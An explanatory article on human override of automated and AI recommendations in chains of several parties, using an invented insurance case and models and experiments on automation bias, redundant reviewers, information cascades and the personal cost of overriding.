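# Human override of automated and AI recommendations in chains of several parties

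## Override, authority and the chain of decision

Human override is a person's decision to reject, change or stop what an automated system recommends or is doing. Organisations rely on it wherever software helps decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a medical treatment. A recommendation often passes through a chain of people, organisations and systems before it takes effect, and several of those people may have the right to refuse it. Wrong recommendations still get through, and psychologists, economists, engineers and lawyers have each explained part of the reason.

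### A payment stops

In an invented case, an 81-year-old woman is recovering from a broken hip in a care home, and her health insurer pays for the stay. The insurer uses an outside vendor's software, which compares her with past patients and predicts when she can go home. On day 15 it puts the chance that she will be ready by day 17 at 62 per cent and recommends that payment stop then. The night before, she fell on her way to the bathroom. The night nurse noted the fall in the care home's own records, which the software does not read. So the recommendation is wrong, and three people could still intervene.

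| Link | What the person sees | What the person may do | Time available | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer, a nurse at the insurer | The date, the 62 per cent, last week's therapy scores | Agree, propose another date, ask the care home for more records | Ten minutes, with forty cases a day | A team leader who counts closed cases |
| Medical director, a doctor at the insurer | One page with the date and the reviewer's entry, "criteria met" | Sign, refuse, send the case back | Two minutes | The insurer's head of operations |
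| Care home manager | The patient, the nurse's notes, a notice that payment ends | Ask the insurer to reconsider, keep the patient unpaid, discharge her | Two days | The home's owner |

Nobody here is especially careless. The reviewer compares the date with the therapy scores, finds they fit, and records "criteria met". The director sees that a nurse has looked at the case, and signs. The manager knows about the fall, but the letter is signed by a doctor, so she books the transport home.

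What an override can achieve depends on when it comes. If the reviewer or the director rejects the recommendation on day 15, nothing has happened to the patient yet. If the manager telephones on day 16 and the director withdraws the notice, he stops an action already under way, and someone has to cancel the transport. If the insurer admits its mistake on day 24, it reverses a completed action. It can pay for the missing week, but it cannot restore the lost therapy or undo a second fall at home. The European Commission's *Article 14* text of the EU's AI Act also separates some of these powers, listing the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output apart from the power to halt a running system with a stop button.

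Even a timely refusal corrects only one decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch results over many cases and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. The director can save this patient, but the software will keep missing falls until somebody tells the vendor.

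### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to override as stated in a rule or job description. Effective authority is the practical ability to override, given the information, time and tools a person has and the penalties that person risks. The medical director has all the formal authority he needs, but with only two minutes and one page to work with, he has little effective authority.

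Economists have studied the same gap between managers and their staff, without software. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who must choose a project. Each puts effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she adopts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, despite having no formal right to decide. To use invented figures, if the director really studies one file in ten and the reviewer understands eight in ten, the reviewer decides 72 per cent of cases. Overload and urgency lower *E* further.

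The superior in this model can sensibly rubber-stamp recommendations as long as her subordinate's aims are not too far from her own and a subordinate who knows nothing admits it. Aghion and Tirole secure the second condition by assuming that some projects are so bad that an uninformed subordinate prefers to recommend doing nothing. That condition does not hold in the payment chain, because a reviewer who has had no time to look still has to enter something, and the software has already supplied a date. The director then defers to the software while believing that he is deferring to a nurse.

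Whoever decides what the others see can also hold effective authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, argues that people who control which evidence and alternatives appear can shape a decision without any right of final approval. It also argues that approval is meaningful only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. The director's page has no line for objections, so the page alone does not give the director everything this standard requires.

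The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later proves to have been right. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI result only if their organisation protects or even encourages such decisions. The paper treats this as obvious rather than presenting it as a finding, though it is plausible for a reviewer whose team leader counts closed cases.

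### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) tried to specify what a person needs to oversee a system well. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

A person has *causal power* if they have the means to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button with a cut wire a pseudo-option. The director has causal power, since payment continues unless he signs. The reviewer has it only if the director reads what she writes. The manager's right to ask for reconsideration is a real option if the insurer answers within two days, but not if it takes a week.

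*Epistemic access* is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including the risk and some action that would reduce it. The manager has it. The reviewer could get it by asking for the nurse's notes, but the therapy scores give her no reason to ask.

*Self-control* is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues are thinking of people who lack it because they are exhausted or drugged, or because their work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A director on his sixtieth nearly identical page of the morning may lack it for that last reason. The EDPS restates the condition more broadly, as agency to override when appropriate, which also covers an employee who is alert but afraid of her employer.

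*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests due weight. Conflicting roles can weaken these intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates. The medical director must protect patients but also answers to the head of operations for the cost of their care. Paperwork can have a similar effect, because someone who must report every override and expects to struggle to justify it may accept a doubtful output. Having to explain overrides may also make people check outputs more carefully, so it is unclear in advance whether a reporting rule will strengthen or weaken oversight.

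The definition is conceptual analysis, and it deliberately leaves open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" because the answer varies by setting. It is harder to apply to a chain because it describes one person. In the payment case, the manager has the knowledge and the director has the power, but nobody has both. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Several people can share that responsibility, but only if each of them meets all three conditions. The definition does not cover groups, although Sterz and colleagues think it could be extended to them. On a strict reading, none of the three professionals who handled the decision to stop payment was fully responsible for it.

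### Automation bias and the limits of monitoring

Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong automated recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the automated system did not report it.

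If the reviewer requests the nurse's notes, the care home sends them, and she still records "criteria met", she makes a commission error under Skitka's definition, whether she never opened the notes or read about the fall and trusted the prediction anyway. A prompt to open the notes might help in the first case but would not help in the second. An omission error could occur if the software also flagged patients at risk of falling and the reviewer looked into falls only when a flag appeared. If the software then failed to flag a patient at risk, she would not ask about falls.

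Whole institutions can make commission errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system, which involved no AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local postmasters. Those who relied on the system preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves, despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault. The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, regardless of who signs the decision.

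Sterz and colleagues point out that people act rationally when they turn their attention away from a system that works reliably, so laziness doesn't explain all of this. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of a deeper difficulty, which lies in the job itself. Bainbridge looked at chemical and power plants and at flight decks, where designers had automated normal operation and left a person to watch and to step in when something went wrong.

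Bainbridge argues that taking over a process in trouble requires skill, and skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching becomes an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when it is rarely used. An operator who runs the plant by hand keeps track of its current state, while one who only monitors it has to work out that state from nothing when a crisis begins. Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated observers could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the attention problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Calling the supervisor does not help either, because the supervisor has had no more practice than the operator.

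The last irony matters most for override. The designers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it, which Bainbridge concluded is an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster and by precise rules, no human can verify in real time that it follows those rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should count.

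Some of this does not apply to the insurer. A reviewer reads a file rather than watching a reactor, and a decision about care can't be reduced to fully specified rules. She can catch the error without recomputing the prediction, because one line in the nurse's notes is enough. The point about practice does apply. A director who has signed summaries for three years has gone that long without judging whether patients with broken hips are ready to go home, yet the reviewer is supposed to send him the hard cases.

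### What several parties add

The problems above can arise with one operator and one machine. A chain of several parties adds others. One is that information is divided. The vendor knows which records the software reads, the insurer knows the rules of coverage, and the care home knows the patient. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when relevant cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". Lawyers call the wider pattern the many-hands problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, describes responsibility, control and knowledge so fragmented that no participant has a complete view of the risks. Another problem is that uncertainty can be dropped as a decision is passed along. The software gave its prediction a probability of 62 per cent, the reviewer wrote "criteria met", and the notice gave day 17 as the end of payment. Each step fairly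 summarised the one before, but the notice presented the prediction as fact.

Differences in rank affect who speaks up and what people pass on. The reviewer would have to tell a doctor that she doubts the date, and the manager would have to tell a company that pays for many of her beds. In one version of their model, Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may communicate less when the superior has the formal right to decide, because the subordinate fears what the superior will do once well informed. Similarly, a care home that expects the insurer to use detailed notes to shorten other stays has a reason to keep its notes short.

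When two people share responsibility, the reviewer can treat the director's signature as the real check while the director relies on the reviewer's entry. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their oversight template on a hiring system, writing down each person's role revealed a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two designated overseers. They identified this risk on paper and did not observe an actual failure. Even if both people work hard, a second check adds little when it fails on the same cases as the first. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors overrule a subordinate less often when several of them must all agree to do so.

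The right to override a recommendation changes when a decision passes from one organisation to another. The insurer's director can refuse the recommendation, while the care home's manager can only ask the insurer to reconsider. The insurer closes its file when it sends the notice, which is about when the consequences begin at the care home. The manager is best placed to see a mistake, but by then the people who could correct it have moved on to other files.

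### More overriding is not better in itself

A chain that rejected every recommendation would stop all the wrong ones but would be useless. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of oversight as intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting a system that works well, and they count harm from human intervention among the risks to reduce. Sterz and colleagues note that people override accurate outputs when they trust a system too little or themselves too much. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge reports a study in which performance got worse with computer aid because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

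Suppose that 10 of every 100 recommendations to stop payment are wrong. One reviewer rejects 8, all of them wrong. Another rejects 20, of which 4 are wrong. The second reviewer has a higher override rate, the share of all recommendations that people reject or change (20 per cent against 8), but a lower catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that she stops (40 per cent against 80). She has also rejected 16 sound recommendations. An insurer may reasonably accept some unnecessary days in care to prevent one unsafe discharge, but neither rate can determine how many, because that depends on a judgement about harm. The insurer can calculate the override rate from its own files, but to calculate the catch rate it has to know which recommendations were wrong, and it may learn that only when a patient comes to harm or a family appeals.

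## Models of why extra reviewers may add little

An insurer that adds reviewers to raise a poor catch rate may gain little, even though by simple probability the improvement should be large. Several models explain why, and most of them don't assume that anyone is lazy or foolish.

### Combining checks

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong recommendations and misses 30 per cent. Suppose also that three such reviewers work independently, meaning that each is no more likely to miss a wrong recommendation that another reviewer missed than one that reviewer caught. A wrong recommendation then gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

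If the three reviewers rely on one another, each may skim the file and catch only 40 per cent of errors. Together they would then miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent, which is little better than the 30 per cent that one careful reviewer would miss alone. If each caught fewer than about 33 per cent, the three would do worse than that one reviewer. Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing. How much of it occurs among people checking automation has to be measured in experiments.

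Missing information is harder to fix, because more effort does not help. Suppose that in 20 per cent of cases the fact that would expose the error is absent from every reviewer's file, as the patient's fall was absent from the insurer's. Three careful reviewers would miss all of those cases and 2.7 per cent of the rest, or about 22 per cent in total (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027). One careful reviewer with the same gap would miss 44 per cent, so the other two do help, but a hundred reviewers would still miss 20 per cent. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several checks at once a common-cause failure. A wrong entry in a shared database, the kind of fault at issue in the missile strike on Minab in Iran, has the same effect.

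| Who checks (illustrative figures) | Wrong recommendations that get through |
|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 30% |
| Three careful reviewers, independent | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers who each catch 40% | 21.6% |
| Three careful reviewers, with the key fact missing for all of them in 20% of cases | 22.2% |
| Two careful reviewers with that gap, and a third who uses other records | 8.2% |

The last row assumes that the third reviewer catches 70 per cent of whatever the other two let through, including cases where their files are incomplete. So the insurer would gain far more from asking somebody at the care home than from hiring another doctor to read the same page. The same caution applies to software that checks software. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which proposes a committee of AI agents to help review scientific papers, would not count agents that share a model or training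 distribution as independent confirmation.

Extra reviewers also reject sound recommendations. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them and any one reviewer can stop a case, three reviewers stop about 14 per cent. If the insurer required two objections out of three, needless rejections would fall to under 1 per cent, but even careful, independent reviewers would let through 21.6 per cent of the wrong recommendations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) considers a similar rule, which sends a case to outside resolution once a set number of critics flag it. The paper expects more critics to improve coverage, but also to cause free-riding, needless escalation and false alarms that spread as critics influence one another. It proposes rewarding complaints that contribute to a correct verdict and penalising unnecessary ones, but concedes that it may be hard to tell which complaints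 were informative.

### Why a sensible reviewer checks less

A fall from 70 to 40 per cent can happen without laziness. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system and then verify the result. The worker weighs the personal benefit of success against the effort required, and the employer faces a different trade-off. Checking helps only when the AI has made an error, so its value falls in proportion to the AI's error rate, while the effort of checking stays the same.

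In their illustrative payoffs, the worker gains 8 units from success and loses 6 from failure. Take a worker who would spend 2.5 units doing the task by hand and whose verification reliability, the model's measure of skill at finding AI errors, is 1. Their formulas imply that if the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, this worker does best by checking hard enough to catch about 58 per cent of its errors. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, even a little checking takes more effort than it is worth, so the worker does none. Undetected errors fall from about 15 per 100 tasks to 5, and the employer may be quite happy with that, but the human check no longer contributes anything.

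Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in workers' ability to verify can separate someone who does every task by hand from someone who delegates every task. The employer can be worse off even though the worker has weighed everything correctly, because the worker does not bear the employer's losses.

This model contains only one worker, and in a chain each person has even less reason to check. If a colleague will catch 70 per cent of the errors a reviewer lets through, the reviewer's own checking changes the outcome for only three errors in ten. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a similar trap in science, where reviewers face pressure to check less even though they would prefer a more productive scientific community.

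Better AI can increase the number of reviewers while reducing their average effort. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models AI-assisted peer review at academic journals, where a person invited to review a paper can decline, do the work, or accept and let AI do most of it. Once the AI is good enough, some people who would have declined accept without making the effort. An editor who counted only completed reviews would see an improvement even though average effort had fallen.

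### Sagan on redundancy

Human redundancy means giving the same check to more than one person in the hope that one catches what another misses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

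One of Sagan's reasons is what he calls common-mode error, which includes more than a gap in everybody's file. An added component can itself introduce a fault that brings down the whole system. A second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but each additional engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, an added guard could be an insider who works for the attackers. His other reasons are shirking, which is close to social loafing, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they believe the system has become safer.

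Adding a person to an approval chain can introduce faults in much the same way. If the insurer adds a clerk to summarise files for the director, the clerk may leave out a line that would have let the director catch an error.

The designer Don Norman supported Sagan's argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), using the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers, and thinks that fewer would have had a better chance of finding it. Shirking alone is an unlikely explanation, because a hundred independent reviewers would do worse than one careful reviewer only if each caught less than about 1.2 per cent of errors. It seems more likely that most of the Genesis reviewers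 never examined the switches, or that they relied on the same drawings or tests.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's mechanisms and found support for two of them. In the basic version, where new guards bring no side effects, hiring closes the gap in security. In a version with infiltrators and a fixed capacity to supervise guards, security rises, then falls before it reaches the target. The managers then hire more guards, which makes the fall worse. Shirking wastes some of the new guards' effort and aggravates infiltration. Overcompensation does not make hiring backfire in the simulation, but it leaves the system more exposed to a common-mode error. Because Ghaffarzadegan built these mechanisms into the simulation, the results show what would follow if the mechanisms operate but are not evidence that they operate at any real facility.

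Ghaffarzadegan summarises several replies to Sagan's article. Yellman thought that Sagan had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, considered how extra guards could improve or worsen each guard's performance. Apostolakis doubted that adding guards counts as redundancy, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. This objection fits the insurer well, because the director cannot repeat the reviewer's check in two minutes. The two signatures may therefore amount to a single review.

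The basic calculation still holds, and independent, well-motivated reviewers would cut the misses from 30 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Norman sides with Sagan but accepts that redundancy improves safety when the added parts are truly independent, and Ghaffarzadegan's basic model shows the same for guards who stay effective. The disagreement is about how often organisations manage to create such reviewers, and Norman thinks they seldom do.

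### Why a person with doubts may approve

In an information cascade, unlike in the models described so far, a reviewer who notices a problem approves anyway, because she reasonably gives more weight to what earlier people did than to what she noticed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this happens, and the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model.

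Suppose four doctors, Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev, consider the same proposal in turn. Before anyone studies it, the proposal is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each doctor studies the case and forms a private impression, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Each also sees what the earlier doctors decided, but not why.

Anna has only her own impression, so she follows it. If she approves, the others can tell that her impression was favourable.

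Ben approves if his impression is also favourable. An unfavourable impression cancels Anna's and leaves him with even odds. Bikhchandani and colleagues then have him toss a coin. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) has him follow his own impression, which makes the example simpler. Under that rule, Ben's approval means that his impression was favourable.

Carla's impression is unfavourable, but she knows that Anna and Ben both had favourable ones. Each favourable impression multiplies the odds that the proposal is sound by 7/3, and her own multiplies them by 3/7. The resulting odds are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a 70 per cent chance. If Carla only wants to be right, she should approve.

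Dev can work out that Carla would have approved whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her approval. That leaves him in the same position she was in, and he approves too, whatever his own impression. Everyone after him does the same, so a hundred approvals would rest on the impressions of Anna and Ben alone.

Under this rule, a lead of two starts a cascade. If each person's impression is right 70 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of long chains settle on the wrong answer. If people toss a coin when the odds are even, about 25 per cent do, which is not much better than Anna's 30 per cent error rate on her own. A majority vote among eleven doctors who had each judged the case separately would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

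Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper submitted to one journal after another. Because an acceptance ends the process, later referees can learn only of earlier rejections, so only a cascade of rejections is possible. In a chain of approvals where any refusal stops the recommendation, later reviewers see only approvals, so only a cascade of approvals can occur.

The cascade depends on people seeing decisions without the evidence behind them. If Carla wrote down her doubt, Dev could add it to his own, and a long enough run of doubts would reverse the decision. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence, so new public information can break one, as can a person with better evidence than the rest. The care home manager who knows about the fall has much better evidence than a 70 per cent impression. In this model, she has a reason to defer only if she assumes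 that the insurer's doctor already knows about the fall.

### A machine in first position

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, put an AI prediction at the start of such a sequence. Their setting is social media, where users see an AI label on a news story along with other users' verdicts, but the reasoning also fits a chain of reviewers. Everyone sees the same prediction, and if it is at least as accurate as one person's private impression, the cascade begins with the first human.

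Suppose that the software is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer's impression is right 70 per cent of the time. The odds that the software's recommendation is sound are then 9 to 1. A reviewer with doubts multiplies those odds by 3/7, still finds a 79 per cent chance that the recommendation is sound, and approves it. The next reviewer knows that she would have approved it whatever her impression, so he learns nothing from her approval and reasons in the same way. The record therefore never reflects any reviewer's impression, and the chain is wrong as often as the software, 10 per cent of the time, however many people sign.

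*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives a general version of the condition, in which a person's own evidence affects the decision only while the shared belief lies within a certain range. If each person's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, the range is 30 to 70 per cent. Without a machine, a couple of approvals push the shared belief out of the range. A recommendation from a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time puts it outside the range before the first person reviews the case.

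When the software is weaker, reviewers' own impressions affect their decisions. If the software is right only 60 per cent of the time, a reviewer who doubts a recommendation puts the chance that it is sound at 39 per cent, and rejects it. By Lu and colleagues' formulas, a long chain of such reviewers eventually corrects 62 per cent of the software's errors, but also abandons about 11 per cent of its sound recommendations. Improving the software can therefore reduce the share of errors corrected from 62 per cent to zero, even as the total number of errors falls.

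Following the machine may still be the right policy. In this example, it produces fewer errors overall once the software is right more than about 84.5 per cent of the time. But if leaving an error uncorrected does four times as much harm as abandoning a sound recommendation, the software must be right more than about 96 per cent of the time for following it to do less harm. With that weighting, following software that is right 90 per cent of the time would produce fewer errors but more harm.

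A director who sees the software's recommendation and three approvals might take the approvals for independent judgements and conclude that the recommendation is 99 per cent likely to be sound, when the correct figure is still 90 per cent. Lu and colleagues show that this overconfidence grows with each additional approval.

They also simulated two remedies. The first was to show different people predictions from different AI models, which kept more independent evidence in the record and helped across a wide range of conditions. The second was to call in an expert when a group was slow to agree, since agreement takes longer on average when the AI is wrong. This helped mainly when people were still acting on their own impressions. If everyone follows the AI from the start, the group agrees quickly even when the AI is wrong, so no expert is called.

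### What a mistaken override costs

The people in these cascades want only to be right, but an employee also has to think about what will happen to her if she is wrong. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let *Co* be what she personally loses if she overrides a sound recommendation, and *Cf* what she personally loses if she follows a wrong one.

Overriding is a mistake only if the recommendation was sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *Co*. The expected cost of following is *p* × *Cf*. She overrides when following would cost her more, and rearranging the inequality gives the rule

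*p* > *Co* / (*Co* + *Cf*).

If a mistaken override and a missed error are equally bad for a reviewer, she overrides when she thinks the recommendation is more likely than not to be wrong. If a mistaken override is four times as bad for her, she needs to be more than 80 per cent sure, so she will still sign a recommendation that she thinks is 75 per cent likely to be wrong.

Sharing a decision can raise this threshold. Suppose three people would split the blame for following a wrong recommendation, while anyone who overrides a sound one takes all of the blame. Then *Cf* is a third of *Co*, and each person needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the recommendation is wrong before overriding it. Someone solely responsible for either mistake would need to be only more than 50 per cent sure.

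*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops the same idea in a model of a decision-maker who chooses between a safe and a risky action. The organisation cares only about the outcome. The decision-maker cares about it too, but suffers an extra penalty for a mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation. In one example, an algorithm advises a judge to jail a defendant. If she releases him and he commits a crime, she suffers both the ordinary loss from that error and the penalty. In the formula above, *Co* is the sum of the two, and *Cf* is the loss from jailing someone who would not have committed a crime. If the ordinary losses from the two errors are equal, a penalty three times that size raises her threshold from 50 to 80 per cent.

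The same model shows how blame could change the decision in the payment case. Suppose that stopping payment too early does four units of harm and a needless extra week of care does one. Without any penalty, the reviewer should override whenever the chance of error exceeds 20 per cent. The doubting reviewer in the previous example, whose software is right 90 per cent of the time, put that chance at about 21 per cent, so she should reject the recommendation. A penalty of three units for granting a needless week against the software's advice would raise her threshold to 50 per cent, and she would then accept the recommendation, even though her evidence and her concern for the patient had not changed.

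McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties make people follow recommendations more often and leave the organisation worse off, or at best no better off. In some settings, giving people a recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving them none. The distortion is greatest in hard cases, where an error is likely whatever the person does, because someone who is certain of the right answer has no reason to fear the penalty. The organisation can also no longer learn from people's decisions what they privately knew, and in a chain, neither can anyone who decides later.

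They justify the penalty by pointing to how institutions treat mistakes. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice, and a hiring manager can defend a poor choice more easily if the algorithm recommended the candidate. They expect a smaller penalty for departing from a recommendation in the cautious direction because, for example, nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. At an insurer, the cautious departure may bring the larger penalty, since an unnecessary week of care appears in the accounts. These arguments about incentives are plausible, but records of how judges respond to recommendations provide a more direct test.

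The model implies that if people are too afraid to reject a particular recommendation, the algorithm should make it less often. It can also answer "don't know" in uncertain cases, or withhold a middling risk score. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if a neutral answer carries no penalty, some way of issuing recommendations does at least as well as either the person or the machine deciding alone. The designer would have to know how strongly people fear the penalty to find the best way. An organisation could also reduce the penalty itself without changing the algorithm.

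### How large the effects are

Lu and colleagues compared their cascade model with data from an earlier experiment, and the comparison shows how far a model can be from actual behaviour. The data came from 480 sequences in which 11 people, one after another, judged whether a news story was real. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and people's own impressions were right about 51.5 per cent of the time. Fully rational participants who knew these figures would have given the AI's prediction as much weight as about 18 independent impressions, so they would have copied it every time.

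Participants gave the AI's prediction as much weight as three to six earlier judgements, and the most weight when they saw it before forming their own impression. Among those who saw it afterwards, the average person gave it only about half the weight of their own impression. A minority relied on it heavily enough to start a cascade at once. The cascade model correctly predicted the direction of the effect, since groups that had seen a wrong AI prediction usually settled on the wrong answer, but it greatly overstated the strength. An insurer cannot assume the measured weights apply to its reviewers, because they have professional training and an employer who may penalise them.

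The other models have the same limitation. If reviewers who share a case each still catch 65 per cent of errors, three independent reviewers miss about 4 per cent, and social loafing hardly matters. If they each catch 40 per cent, they miss nearly 22 per cent. The formula works for either catch rate, and only observing people at work can show which is closer to the truth.

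## Experiments on people checking automation alone and in pairs

Psychologists have mostly studied how people check automation in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They usually insert wrong recommendations on purpose, so they know exactly what share people catch, which an insurer rarely knows. They can also give the same task to one person or to two and measure how much the second person adds.

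### One person with an automated aid

In the first experiment of the NASA report, Skitka had 80 students each fly eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on the symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and the gauges were always right.

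The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or the gauges contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, although a glance at the right part of the screen would have revealed each error.

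Yet the aid improved performance overall, from 83.68 correct responses out of 100 to 88.67. Skitka's averages imply that students with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events on which it worked, and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which it failed. The aid was worth having unless the errors it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the errors it prevented. An employer who looked only at the total score would miss the new kind of error.

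The students relied on the aid even though they did not think it was infallible. On average they estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who believed more strongly that the aid made their responses more accurate, or that it allowed them to hand over responsibility for the map and the gauges, tended to make more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. But Skitka asked about these beliefs after the flights, so students who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they had done.

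Skitka used written scenarios to find out whether people make commission errors because they never look at the contrary evidence or because they look and trust the machine anyway. In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying an airliner after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second engine was failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. On average the students showed no preference for the computer and generally went with whichever source was said to be more reliable. The distance made no difference.

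Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulation had mostly failed to look at the gauges. If that also holds for the insurer's case reviewer, putting the night nurse's notes on the same screen as the prediction should help more than warning the reviewer not to trust the software. But the scenarios gave students both pieces of evidence, stated the odds and left them nothing else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A reviewer with forty cases a day may therefore skip the notes even when they are on the same screen.

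The simulated aid also failed in 12 of 100 events, far more often than most systems that organisations would put into use, so the students had regular reminders to check it. Someone who oversees software that errs once in a thousand cases gets very few reminders and may check even less than the students did. Professionals might check more, because they have more experience and more to lose than students earning course credit. However, the 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it.

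More recent experiments with AI have produced very different catch rates. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI mislabelled an item, tutors got it wrong 66 per cent of the time and online participants 75.5 per cent. People without AI suggestions made fewer errors on those items. The tutors' advantage over online participants was no longer statistically significant when the AI gave written reasons without highlighting the relevant text.

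*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers who checked default judgment cases against a list of requirements. A court enters a default judgment against a party who has not responded to a claim. With AI assistance, the reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either unassisted people or the AI alone. They followed some wrong recommendations that unassisted reviewers would have avoided, but gained more from accepting correct ones.

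The two studies measure over-reliance differently. The tutoring figures include every wrong answer on an item where the AI was also wrong, even if the person would have made the same mistake unaided. The court study counts only mistakes that people without the AI did not make. The difference in results may come partly from these definitions and partly from the tasks, since a reviewer can check a legal file against one requirement at a time. Neither study gives a general catch rate that the insurer could use.

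### Adding a copilot

For the second experiment in the NASA report, Skitka recruited 144 students and had 48 fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. Skitka et al. (2000) later published the comparison in an aviation psychology journal as *Automation bias and errors*. The roles of pilot and copilot were assigned at random within each pair, so neither student had real authority over the other. Both had to monitor the gauges and the map, but only the pilot could press the buttons. The copilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's other duties.

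Skitka also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they must. A third group also had to check, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Neither having a copilot nor the "Verify" prompt made a detectable difference to either number.

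Training affected only commission errors. Crews with the normal training followed 3.84 wrong instructions and crews who had to verify followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Crews who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Knowing why people fail to check seems to have worked better than an order to check, but the crews who had learned about the errors still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

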